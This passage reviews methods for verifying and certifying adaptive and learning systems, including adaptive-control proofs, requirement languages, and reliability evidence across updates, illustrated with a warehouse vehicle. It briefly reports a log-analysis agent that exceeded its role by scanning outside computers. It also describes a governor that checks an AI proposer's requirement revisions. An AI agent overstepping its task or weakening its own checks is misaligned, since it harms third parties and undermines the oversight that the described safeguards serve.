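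The most detailed attempt to reconcile the two is *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It works through DO-178, the standard for airborne software, with an adaptive flight controller as the example. A learned parameter can take infinitely many values, so engineers can't show by review, testing or conventional analysis that the software meets its requirements for all of them. Testers also struggle to specify a test's expected output, because it depends on what the system has learned.

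The trailer proof answers the first objection because it covers every value of *k* at once. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that certifiers rely more on mathematical analysis and less on testing. Their safety objectives call for a proof of stability, and they suggest techniques such as limiting every learned parameter, using dead bands, and learning only when there is enough excitation. They also want monitors that detect when an assumption of the proof no longer holds.

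For digital controllers, they recommend models that advance in discrete steps. Suppose the trailer's computer reads the angle and sets the steering only once a second. Even with the correct *k* of 3, an angle of 1 degree becomes 2.4 degrees on the other side a second later, and the swings keep growing. The continuous-time proof is still valid, but only for a controller that adjusts the steering continuously.

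Wilkinson and colleagues thought their approach needed no major change to the regulatory framework, but they identified two missing techniques: a way to sort learned states into a manageable number of classes for testing, and a way to measure how much of the learned range the verification has covered. They also asked for a demonstration on a real adaptive system. Two years later, in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018) still included certification gaps among the problems to address.

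### Neural networks that adapt online

The same proof can cover a neural network. At larger angles the trailer no longer follows a straight-line equation, so replace *ax* with an unknown curve *f*(*x*). Suppose the engineers train a network before release and freeze all of it except the last layer. The frozen layers turn the angle into features φ₁(*x*), …, φₙ(*x*), and the last layer adds these up with adjustable weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ. If some fixed weights *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ would reproduce the curve exactly, the controller can use

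*u* = −*mx* + *m*·*r* − (*w*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(*x*))

*dw*ᵢ/*dt* = *g*·*e*·φᵢ(*x*).

Let *V* be *e*²/2 plus the sum of (*w*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²/(2*g*) over all the weights. The unknown terms cancel as before, and *dV*/*dt* is again −*me*², so the argument does not depend on the number of weights.

In practice no choice of weights will match the curve exactly. If ε is the mismatch that remains with the best weights, then

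*dV*/*dt* = −*me*² + *e*ε.

With *m* = 2 and a mismatch of at most 0.2 degrees per second, *V* falls whenever the error is larger than 0.1 degrees. Below that, *V* can rise and the weights can drift, so the controller again needs a dead zone or projection. The 0.2 limit also holds only at angles where the engineers have established it. If they checked the network up to 20 degrees and the trailer folds to 40, the guarantee no longer holds, so they must separately prove that the trailer stays within 20 degrees.

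Adapting the earlier layers as well makes the proof harder. The weights no longer enter the equation as a simple sum, and the unknown terms do not cancel completely, so the engineers need a limit on what remains. Wilkinson and colleagues listed as an open question whether formal methods could show that a neural network remains stable under all normal and abnormal inputs. Based on the equations, the number of weights seems to matter less than whether anyone can establish a trustworthy limit on ε.

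Proofs therefore extend to learning when engineers know the form of the uncertainty in advance. For the trailer, they knew where the unknown *a* appeared in the equation and how large it could be, and the controller could measure its own error at every moment. The braking proof for the second warehouse similarly relied on a fixed range of floors and a known formula. But for an obstacle detector that learned in operation, no one can write an equation with a few unknown constants that relates pixels to sheets of clear plastic, and a sheet that the detector misses produces no error signal until the vehicle drives into it.

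## What should a requirement say about a component whose behaviour changes?

Control engineers could prove something about the trailer because they had a short, clear requirement that the tracking error must stay bounded and go to zero. This requirement stays the same whatever value the controller learns. Few learned components have such a clear requirement, so engineers must first decide what kind of requirement to write.

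### Four things a requirement can constrain

A requirement can constrain a learning component's behaviour at every moment, its average performance, the way it learns, or the outcome in the world. The warehouse vehicle could have one requirement of each kind.

| What the requirement constrains | Requirement for the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|
| Behaviour at every moment | At every stop on a dry, level floor, the vehicle halts before the obstacle. |
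| Average performance | Over any week, the vehicle halts before the obstacle in at least 99.9 per cent of stops. |
| Learning process | The predictor learns only from stops on dry floor, moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new value, and never holds an estimate above 2.1 metres per second squared. |
| Outcome | In any year, the fleet injures nobody. |

The first requirement rules out every collision on a dry, level floor, but it allows a vehicle that hardly moves. The vehicle whose high-speed estimate stuck at too low a value would always comply. The engineers therefore need a second requirement for useful work, such as moving an average of 20 pallets an hour over a shift. An average is acceptable here because one slow hour doesn't hurt anyone.

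An average success rate is a poor way to specify stopping. A vehicle that makes 200 stops a day makes 1,400 a week, so the 99.9 per cent requirement allows one failure a week. If the vehicle visits the painted aisle only once a week, it could hit an obstacle there on every visit and still comply.

The requirement on the learning process is the easiest to check, because an engineer can read the update rule in the code and look up the current estimate. But it does not cover stopping. With 2.0 metres of clear floor, an estimate of 2.1 is just low enough for the vehicle to stop in time in the painted aisle. On a dusty floor that allows a deceleration of only 1.0, the same vehicle would need 2.69 metres, so it would hit the obstacle even though it had followed its learning rule exactly. The limit of 2.1 protects people only if no floor is worse than painted concrete, and engineers have to state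 that assumption alongside the limit, as they would in a contract.

The warehouse owner cares about the outcome, but it also depends on other people. A dangerous fleet may injure nobody for a year because the workers have learned to jump aside, while a safe fleet may fail the requirement because somebody trips over a parked vehicle. The result also comes only after a year, by which time each vehicle has updated its estimate 73,000 times.

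For the stopping problem, the engineers can start from the outcome, derive the requirement that must hold at every moment, and then look for a learning rule that guarantees it on the floors they expect. This is possible for the predictor because a braking formula connects its estimate to the stopping distance, but the obstacle detector has no such formula.

### Specification by data and by scenario

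For components like the obstacle detector, the National Academies describe a method called scenario-driven development. Designers first divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway. A scenario may also specify the weather, parked vehicles, or an attacker who tries to fool the cameras. For each scenario and each learned component, they then specify how much training data the component needs and what properties the data must have.

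To set an accuracy target, designers collect some data, train a trial version and plot its accuracy against the number of examples. Suppose the obstacle detector misses 8 per cent of pallets in dim light after training on 1,000 images and 4 per cent after 10,000. If each further tenfold increase halves the error, a target of 1 per cent will take a million images. The designers may decide that a brighter lamp is cheaper. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the component's error rate and the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the system.

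The properties are harder to choose. The study finds that designers need to specify the "dimensions of variability" that the data must cover, such as the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles, and need new tools to do so. In the example of the hanging plastic sheet, the designers had omitted transparency.

A catalogue, unlike one large pool of data, lets engineers demand a lower error rate where a mistake would do more harm, and it keeps training from neglecting rare scenarios in favour of common ones. The National Academies also recommend that a separate verification team write its own data requirements, and they treat close agreement between independent teams as a sign that the requirements are sound. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams all overlook the same condition, as they might if they had worked only in warehouses without plastic sheets.

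The specification stays incomplete however long the catalogue is, so safety depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their two responses. Suppose a predictor learns the grip of an aisle from stops at its two ends, both on clean floor. Under this assumption, the grip in the middle should be similar, but there may be a patch of oil there.

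Most of the data for a component that learns in operation arrives after the designers have finished, a difficulty that the catalogue does not address. The designers can still set requirements for this data, but the wording matters. Suppose half of the vehicle's last 100 records must come from painted concrete. Fifty clean stops followed by fifty painted ones would comply, yet three clean stops in a row are enough to make the painted aisle unsafe. A better rule would let the predictor learn from a clean stop only if the last record it learned from was a painted one. If the estimate started at 2.0 and all records came from these two floors, it would then never rise above 2.05, which is low enough for the painted aisle at 2.0 metres of clear floor.

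### Requirements that allow for adaptation

Software engineers faced a related problem with self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour when conditions change. Traditional requirements use the word "shall" and allow no exceptions, even though a network can fail or a sensor can break. An engineer could list an alternative for each such event, but only if somebody had foreseen it.

*RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) offers a different solution, a requirements language of the same name. Engineers mark each "shall" statement as invariant if the system must always satisfy it. If it need not, and conditions may make the statement impossible to satisfy, they loosen it with a phrase such as "as early as possible" or "as many as possible". In one of the paper's examples, an office synchronises the contact lists on a worker's devices. The original requirement is that all devices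 hold the same data at all times. The relaxed version requires as many devices as possible to agree, and eventually all of them.

For the vehicle, the engineers would keep "shall stop before any obstacle" as an invariant and relax a delivery requirement:

*The vehicle SHALL deliver each pallet AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE.*

They would also fill in four fields. ENV names the relevant property of the environment, here the floor's grip. MON lists what the vehicle can measure, which is its speed and braking distance. REL gives the braking formula, which is used to work out the grip from those measurements. DEP records which other requirements the relaxation affects, such as the loading dock's timetable. Filling in the fields is useful even if nobody ever runs the specification, because it shows whether the vehicle has the measurements it needs to adapt.

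The language defines the relaxed phrases in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Immediate delivery satisfies "as early as possible" to degree 1, and the degree falls as time passes. If the engineers choose 1/(1 + *t*/10), with *t* in minutes, a delivery after 10 minutes scores 0.5 and one after 90 minutes scores 0.1. The score never reaches zero, and *RELAX* acknowledges that the phrase technically permits the event at any later time, so no delivery could break the requirement. Engineers who want a limit have to add a fixed deadline.

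A second approach keeps the original requirements strict but specifies how often they may fail. In *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011) define an awareness requirement as a requirement about the success or failure of another requirement. In their example of an ambulance dispatch system, ambulances should arrive within 10 minutes in 60 per cent of cases and within 15 minutes in 80 per cent, measured daily. Searches of the call database should succeed 95 per cent of the time each week, and that weekly target should be met 75 per cent of the time over a month. Another requirement is that a success rate should not fall two months in a row. Some types of awareness requirement imitate a standard industrial controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

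Awareness requirements can also refer to assumptions about the surroundings, which is their most useful feature for a learning component. During ten clean stops the vehicle's success rate stays at 100 per cent, so a requirement on that rate gives no warning that the painted aisle has become unsafe. The engineers could instead record the assumption that the vehicle never makes three clean stops in a row. A monitor would then report at the third stop that the assumption had failed.

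One of the ambulance examples changes a target automatically. If the service misses its daily arrival targets, the system alerts its users and lowers the targets by 10 percentage points, to 50 and 70 per cent. To avoid repeating the same alert every day, it sends a new one only if the service gets worse. But if the rule kept applying, six failures would bring the 10-minute target down to zero. An alert threshold can reasonably move this way, as long as somebody also keeps the original target.

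Souza, Lapouchnian and Mylopoulos propose a general form for such changes in *(Requirement) Evolution Requirements for Adaptive Systems*. Stakeholders write rules in advance. For example, a rule might replace a requirement with a weaker one if it fails more than a certain number of times in a week. Other rules retry a failed task, strengthen a requirement that the system meets easily, or pass the problem to a person. In their ambulance example, the system may relax one of its trend requirements at most once a year, but managers decide whether to hire staff to handle a surge in calls.

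The vehicle's engineers could use the same form with different rules for lowering and raising the speed limit. After any stop in which the predictor understates the distance by more than 0.4 metres, the vehicle would lower the limit by a tenth. Only a supervisor would be allowed to raise it again, because an unjustified increase could injure somebody, while an unnecessary reduction would mean fewer deliveries.

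All of this works better if the running system holds its requirements in a form it can use. Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues argue in *Requirements-Aware Systems* that requirements should be run-time entities, so that a system can work out how far it is satisfying them and use that when it adapts. They took the idea from software architecture, which engineers once recorded only in design documents and later represented inside running programs. Bencomo, Whittle and colleagues said in a companion paper, *Requirements reflection* (2010), that they knew of no approach that fully supported treating requirements this way.

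The idea could help at the pedestrian crossing, where the 6-metre distance to the sensor became too short when the vehicles learned to go faster. Suppose the fleet's software stored the rule that this distance must be at least 3 seconds times the highest permitted speed, instead of a fixed figure. As soon as the permitted speed rose, the software would detect that the sensor was too close. It could then hold the vehicles to 2.0 metres per second near the crossing until somebody moved the sensor.

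Anda and Amyot (2022), in *Self-Adaptation Driven by SysML and Goal Models*, reviewed 52 articles on languages for modelling systems and languages for modelling what people want from them. They found that support for modelling adaptation had steadily improved, but support for analysing it was weak. Few of the techniques that combine the two kinds of language explicitly target adaptation, and the strategies they help generate are predefined for expected conditions.

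### Requirements found by watching the system

In the approaches above, people decide before release which requirements may be relaxed. Teams that build generative AI agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools on a user's behalf, often discover requirements after they have built an agent. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States for *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*. They describe a cycle in which a team decides roughly what it needs, builds an agent, evaluates its behaviour, and finds requirements that nobody had written down.

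One practitioner described a log-analysis agent that took its assigned role of "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside computers. The practitioner proposed completely rewriting its instructions. Another team reviewed its agent's failures, added a requirement against unfounded confidence and delayed the release. Over several rounds of revision, a general description of the task turns into a set of test cases, limits and acceptable scores. Practitioners disagreed about whether the agent's written instructions were a requirement or part of the program, since they act as both.

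The study adds evidence about what teams do, which most of the earlier proposals lack. Cannavale and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and asked only six participants to check the resulting theory, so the study can't show how common the cycle is. They also report an exception, a small and well-defined project whose first requirements were nearly right.

The paper contrasts its findings with the older idea of requirements at run time, in which self-adaptive systems respond automatically to uncertainty in the environment. Agent developers respond instead to uncertainty about the agent itself, and people revise the requirements during development. This cycle of revision is therefore closer to the outer loop of retraining and re-release than to learning in operation.

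It also carries a risk that the older methods largely avoid. A team that writes its acceptance criteria after watching the agent can fit them to whatever the agent does. Adding a requirement after a failure makes the criteria stricter, but dropping a test the agent keeps failing makes them looser, and both can look like learning from experience. The team can guard against this by recording why each criterion changed and by testing the agent on cases that didn't influence the change.

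### May a requirement be revised in operation?

That precaution becomes essential if an AI proposes the changes while the system is running. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) sets out a scheme for this. It applies to requirements of one form: a given response must follow a given trigger within a time window, in at least a specified share of cases.

Suppose a vehicle must leave a warehouse aisle within 60 seconds of a supervisor's call to clear it, in at least 90 per cent of cases. The warehouse then installs longer shelves. The vehicles have further to drive and often take 70 seconds, so the monitor reports repeated violations. The 60-second limit may be out of date, but a program that can rewrite the requirement could also end the violations by raising the limit to ten minutes.

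Lanotte splits the requirement into parts that the designers protect and parts that may change:

trigger = protected trigger OR adjustable trigger

response = protected response AND adjustable response.

Here the protected trigger could be an emergency call, and the adjustable trigger any other call. Because of the OR, no revision can stop emergency calls from counting as triggers. The protected response is that the vehicle has left the aisle, and because of the AND, no revision can count a response as successful unless that has happened. The designers also fix a set of permitted time limits and success rates, for example at most 90 seconds and at least 90 per cent.

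When a detector finds that the success rate has fallen, an AI proposer studies the records so far and suggests revisions to the requirement. The scheme does not depend on the proposer's quality or motives. A separate program, the governor, rejects any suggestion that changes a protected part, changes more than one adjustable part, or falls outside the permitted set. It selects at most one of the rest, such as a limit of 90 seconds, and tests it on calls that arrive after the selection. The old requirement stays in force during the test and is replaced only if the new evidence is strong enough.

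The evidence has to be fresh because the proposer chose its suggestion to fit the old records. In one of Lanotte's simulations, a program picked the best of eight candidates on past data. All eight had a true success rate of 89.9 per cent, just below the 90 per cent threshold. A system that adopted the choice immediately was wrong in all 1,000 runs. An ordinary statistical test on fresh data, repeated after each new case, still accepted the candidate in 190 runs, because each check was another opportunity to pass by chance. Lanotte's stricter test, which allows for the repeated checks, did not accept it in any run.

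The version of the requirement in force when a case begins also applies to that case until it ends. Suppose a call arrives 30 seconds before the limit changes from 60 seconds to 90, and the vehicle leaves 75 seconds after the call arrives. The call counts as a failure because the 60-second limit still applies to it. Without this rule, a revision could erase a violation already in progress, and nobody could say what a past success rate had measured.

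### How an average hides a failure

Lanotte's main warning is that a requirement can fail the people it is meant to protect even if its wording never changes. Suppose the governor tests the 90-second limit on 1,000 calls.

| Type of call | Calls | Cleared in time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Emergency | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

The vehicles failed to clear the aisle in 30 of the 50 emergencies, perhaps because emergency calls tend to come when the aisles are crowded. The overall rate is still well above 90 per cent, and would have been 93.1 per cent even if every emergency call had failed. The revision did not change the protected trigger or the protected response that the designers wrote.

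Lanotte therefore requires two tests, one on all cases and one on the protected cases alone. Each test uses a cautious lower bound on the success rate. If *p* is the observed rate, *q* the number of cases and *δ* the permitted chance of error, the bound is

*p* − √(ln(π²*q*² / 6*δ*) / 2*q*).

The error permitted for each test is a small share of the total permitted across every revision the system will ever make. With *δ* = 0.0125 and 1,000 calls, the formula subtracts 9.7 percentage points, so 95.1 per cent becomes 85.4 and the revision is not yet acceptable. If the calls continued in the same proportions, the overall test would pass after about 4,100 calls. The emergency test would never pass, because 40 per cent is too low even before the subtraction.

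Lanotte calculates that, even with no failures, the extra test needs 928 protected cases before the lower bound reaches 90 per cent. If one call in twenty is an emergency, the warehouse must wait for about 18,560 calls, or more than 15 months at 40 calls a day. The rarer the protected cases are, the longer the old requirement stays in force. That delay may be acceptable when the old requirement is only inconvenient, but not when it has become dangerous.

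In the main experiment, Lanotte simulated streams in which every protected case failed and every other case succeeded. Protected cases made up 1, 3, 5 or 7 per cent of a stream, with 200 streams for each share. A governor that tested only the overall success rate accepted the bad revision in every stream at 1, 3 and 5 per cent, and in 167 of 200 at 7 per cent. A governor that also tested the protected cases never accepted it. The proposer was a small trained model that received overall success rates but not the rate for protected cases. It selected the revision that scored best on those figures and had no objective of defeating the governor.

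These results confirm that the program behaves as the mathematics predicts, but they do not show how often the failure would occur in practice, because Lanotte built the streams to contain it. A second set of runs is more informative about how much caution delays acceptance. Protected cases made up a fifth of the total in these runs, and their true success rate varied. When that rate was 80 or 88 per cent, the overall test accepted the revision in all 100 runs and the double test in none. At 92 per cent the revision was good enough, but the double test did not accept it in any run before the simulation ended. At 95 per cent the double test accepted it every time, after a median of 4,177 protected cases.

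In another experiment, the requirement could change repeatedly while the success rate for protected cases fell from 99 to 55 per cent in four stages. With the overall test alone, 27 of 100 simulated histories included a revision that took effect while this rate was below its threshold, compared with none when both tests were used.

Lanotte also simulated 30,000 hospital alarms, a tenth of them critical on average. The proposer suggested extending the response time limit from 3 units to 8. With the longer limit, the success rate was 95.3 per cent overall but only 60.8 per cent for critical alarms. The overall test accepted the change after 3,321 alarms, while the double test rejected it throughout. Lanotte chose the success probabilities rather than taking them from patient records.

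The double test also has gaps. The protected group's success rate is still an average, and it would be 90 per cent if all 45 daytime emergencies succeeded and all 5 at night failed. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which groups matter. The time limit is also shared, so extending it to 90 seconds for ordinary calls extends it for emergencies too. To keep 60 seconds for emergencies, the engineers would have to write a separate requirement that the AI can't revise.

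### What the evidence covers

The only evidence for a revision that passes both tests is the cases in those tests. Applying the result to later cases requires assuming that the process producing the cases stays the same after the new requirement takes effect, which Lanotte calls a stability assumption. Past data cannot establish this, because two warehouses could have identical records up to the change, and the next day one could fill its aisles with seasonal stock while the other carried on as before.

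The test also supports only claims about rates. It could justify a new time limit for clearing aisles, where an occasional late departure is tolerable, but not a change to "stop before any obstacle", because even a 99.9 per cent success rate would permit collisions. The engineers can keep that requirement fixed and use Lanotte's scheme for targets originally stated as rates.

The detector starts the process when the success rate falls, but a fall may mean either that the requirement is out of date or that the vehicles have become worse at meeting it. Lanotte points out that the detector alone cannot distinguish between the two. If worn motors made the vehicles slow to clear an aisle, the scheme would search for a new requirement even though the motors needed repair.

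## How much test evidence survives a change?

A requirement can stay fixed while the component that has to meet it changes, and each changed version starts with no test record of its own. Testing alone can never show that the warehouse vehicle stops before every obstacle, so testers try to show that failures are rare. Suppose they want to show that the vehicle fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 stops. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *N* stops without a failure would be 0.999ᴺ, which drops below 5 per cent at *N* = 2,995. After 2,995 stops without a failure, the testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

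At 200 stops a day, about 3,000 trials take 15 days. If the maker releases an update every week and no evidence carries over, the 52 versions need about 156,000 trials a year, more than twice the 73,000 stops the vehicle makes. A vehicle that updates itself after every stop produces 73,000 versions a year, which would need about 219 million trials.

The count depends on several assumptions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists those in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The tests must have the same mix of conditions as real use, each trial must be independent, and the testers must detect every failure. A nuclear reactor's protection system can satisfy the independence condition because it resets after shutting the reactor down, so every trial starts from the same state,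 but the learning vehicle never resets, and each stop affects the next.

Engineers could restore independence by testing whole histories in simulation. Each trial would start a new vehicle with an estimate of 2.0 and let it run and learn for a simulated year. If 2,995 trials ended without a collision, the engineers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 vehicles would collide in their first year. Later updates would not invalidate this result, because the trials included them. But the simulator would have to reproduce the order in which real vehicles encounter their floors.

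Past use is another source of evidence, but IEC 61508 allows it only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability but say it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to work out how relevant the record is.

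### Bounded changes

Old evidence carries over most directly when engineers can limit how much an update changes the component's outputs. One clean stop raises the vehicle's estimate from 2.0 to 2.05, which lengthens the next stop from 1.93 to 1.96 metres when the painted aisle has 2.0 metres of clear floor. Suppose the engineers recorded how much floor was left after every test stop and can prove that an update lengthens no stop by more than 4 centimetres. Every test that left more than 4 centimetres still counts, and they need to repeat only the others.

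These allowances add up, so ten such updates could use 40 centimetres. The method also needs a limit on how far an update can move the output for any input. The braking formula provides one for the predictor, but engineers would find it much harder to prove one for an obstacle detector across all possible images.

If the component stays the same and only its conditions change, Bishop and Povyakalo's method gives a new bound. They divide the situations a system meets into classes. If class *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of future use and had *n*ᵢ clean tests, a cautious upper bound on the overall failure probability is

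max(*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) × ln(1/*α*),

where *α* is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. The class with the fewest tests for its share of use sets the bound.

In their numerical example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. While the mix of classes in use matches the mix in the tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001. If 10 per cent of use then moves from the most common class to the rarest, the exact bound rises to 0.04, because a system that failed 39 per cent of the time in the rarest class would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all six tests there. Adding 300 tests in that class beforehand would have limited the bound to about 0.0022, and adding 300 in every class would have kept it at 0.001.

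A route planner that learns to prefer different aisles changes the mix of floors in this way. Running the extra tests as a precaution takes fairly little work, at half the original number, but it relies on the failure rate within each class staying the same. The extra tests do not cover an update to the predictor.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When engineers can't limit the change, they may still believe that updates rarely do harm. Bayesian inference can combine this belief with test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and adjusts those probabilities as results arrive. But few engineers can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable result among all priors that fit those beliefs.

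Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new version of a system. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 trials, and 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. In that case, the new version also fails at most once in 1,000 trials. In the remaining 11 per cent, nothing rules out a version that fails every time, so the worst-case chance of failure on the first trial is

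0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111.

Clean trials of the new version quickly reduce this figure:

| Clean trials of the new version | Worst-case chance of failure on the next trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

The first clean trial rules out a version that always fails. After 1,000 clean trials, the least favourable prior puts the 11 per cent of doubt on a failure rate of about 0.002, because a much worse version would probably have failed by then and a better one would do less harm.

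No number of trials can bring the result below 0.001, because the assessor never expressed any confidence that the old version was better than that. The limit disappears if the assessor can justify some confidence that the old version never fails. If that confidence is 50 per cent, 10,000 clean trials reduce the worst case to 0.000037. This might be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but hardly for a learned obstacle detector.

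Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the new one is certainly no worse. That prior can be too optimistic, although it seems cautious. An update might turn a terrible version into a mediocre one, which is more likely than the terrible one to pass the tests and then fail in use.

To compare the method with the 2,995 trials, we need a result in terms of confidence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, derive one for an old version with an extremely long record of safe use. After *n* clean trials of the new version, the worst-case confidence that it meets the target is

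*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Here *p* is the target failure rate, *ε* is a stricter rate the engineers aimed for, and *φ* is the degree of belief that the change did no harm. With *φ* = 0.9, *ε* = 1 in 10,000 and *p* = 1 in 1,000, confidence starts at 90 per cent and reaches 95 per cent after 830 trials without a failure. Weekly updates would then need about 43,000 trials a year instead of 156,000.

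The saving depends heavily on *φ*. However long the old version has run safely, confidence before any new trials can't exceed *φ*, and an engineer who was already 95 per cent sure would need no new trials. Salako and colleagues suggest basing *φ* on how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 updates do harm, a company would need a record of 2,995 updates, all known to be harmless.

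Confidence that no update has done harm also falls with each new update. If each weekly update has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing no harm, the chance that all 52 in a year are harmless is about 0.4 per cent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their results as a first step towards handling experience built up over many changes. They add that a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety.

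The number of new trials needed also depends on how the assessor's belief about the two versions is stated. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues require the belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however good the old one is. Salako and colleagues had used weaker statements, and found that a longer safe record for the old version at first reduced the number of new trials needed, then increased it without limit. Their statements allowed for the new version being bad precisely when the old one was excellent. A very long safe record makes it almost certain that the old one was excellent, so the assessor is left with the possibility that the new one is bad.

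Some of the warehouse vehicle's updates meet the stronger condition. A lower estimate reduces the permitted speed for every length of clear floor, so the vehicle stops sooner and fails only where it would have failed before the update. Evidence about stopping therefore carries over in full. Updates after clean stops do not meet the condition, as in the painted aisle. A general belief that updates rarely do harm would be wrong for these updates, even if most of the fleet's past updates had been harmless.

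Changes to the system itself remain an open problem in more recent work. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) covers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, and leaves software updates for later. Its numerical example gives a worst-case confidence of 84.4 per cent after 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence. That figure is too high, because a prior that meets the paper's conditions gives only 82.7 per cent. This prior has an 80 per cent chance that the car fails once in 10,000 scenarios and a 20 per cent chance that it fails just over once in 1,000.

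An operating log may also record that a vehicle made a wrong decision without recording whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it conservatively. Some decisions are also hard to classify. If a vehicle brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened if it had kept going.

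### Measuring the change

A measurement of the change could replace some of this reliance on belief. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, propose transfer distance, which measures how far the probability distribution of a system's data has moved. One version is the Hellinger distance,

*H*(*P*, *Q*) = √(Σ(√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)² / 2),

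which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a vehicle's stops change from 80 per cent clean floor and 20 per cent painted concrete to half of each, the distance is 0.23.

Cody and colleagues tested the idea on a hydraulic actuator, a device that uses fluid pressure to produce movement. They simulated faults in it, took it apart, rebuilt it and simulated the faults again, collecting 2,269 sensor samples before the rebuild and 2,920 after it. In earlier work, a classifier trained to tell a healthy actuator from a damaged one had been 98 per cent accurate, but after a routine rebuild that left the software unchanged, it did only slightly better than guessing. Retraining with transfer learning raised its accuracy to almost 90 per cent.

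The distances help to explain the failure. Data from the healthy actuator shifted by 0.22, while data from the damaged one shifted by 0.54. Operators usually get only healthy data from a machine in service, which would have made the change look small. The estimates took at least 300 to 350 samples from the rebuilt actuator to settle. A vehicle that updates after every stop would have changed hundreds of times before anyone had a stable measurement.

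A second experiment used a neural network that detected aircraft in overhead images. Cody and colleagues trained it on images from Southern California. Its accuracy was nearly 98 per cent on new images from the same region, but fell to nearly 85 per cent on images from Northern California. They measured how much the images differed with another distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. Its average was 5.60 between two batches of southern images and 5.97 between southern and northern ones.

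Cody and colleagues say that this small increase corresponds to the slight drop in accuracy, and suggest that operators could use such distances to decide whether to deploy a system. But the error rate rose from about 2 to 15 per cent while the distance rose by less than 7 per cent, and they also say that an increase in error of this size could count as failure in critical uses. An operator who saw only the distances would probably have approved the deployment. The distance separated the network's mistakes from its successes more clearly, since northern aircraft that the network missed were about twice as far from the southern aircraft images as those it found (1.99 against 0.94). But operators can calculate this only if they know which images contain aircraft.

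Learning theory connects distance to error through an inequality, which Cody and colleagues write loosely as

new error ≤ old error + distance + constant.

This supports the idea that larger changes are riskier, but an engineer cannot use it to calculate how many old tests still count, because the constant depends on the learning problem and may be large.

Combinatorial coverage is simpler than comparing probabilities. Testers count which combinations of conditions their tests have included. Suppose the warehouse has three kinds of floor, two loads (empty and full) and two light levels (bright and dim). There are 16 possible pairs of conditions, such as a dusty floor with a full load, and six well-chosen tests can cover them all. If the engineers tested every floor with both loads but only in bright light, they covered 11 pairs. When the warehouse adds a night shift, they know to test the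 five missing pairs, which all involve dim light. The count doesn't measure how likely a failure is in an untested pair, and it can't include a condition that nobody thought to list, such as the transparency of a plastic sheet.

### Testing that continues after release

These measurements are most useful when taken repeatedly. In the slides *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems*, Cody proposes a test and evaluation harness for this purpose. The harness is a system that takes in descriptions of the current state of the learned component, the larger system around it and the operating environment, and outputs evaluations of the component.

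Cody mainly objects to how current practice uses held-out data, which developers set aside during training and use for testing afterwards. A good score on this data can show that the learning algorithm works as intended. It doesn't show that the model will work across the conditions it meets in service, because the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data. Software tests can check the model's input-output behaviour, and hardware tests can check it after integration. The harness is meant to connect these tests to what the whole system has to achieve.

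For the warehouse vehicle, a harness could use the learned estimate, the brake temperature and the next day's routes to calculate the stopping distance on each floor along the way. With 2.0 metres of clear floor, it would report the painted aisle as unsafe after the third clean stop, without any new trials. The obstacle detector has no formula like the one for braking, so its harness would have to rely on sampled tests or indirect measures such as transfer distance. Cody offers a concept rather than a tested design, and leaves standard harness architectures to further studies.

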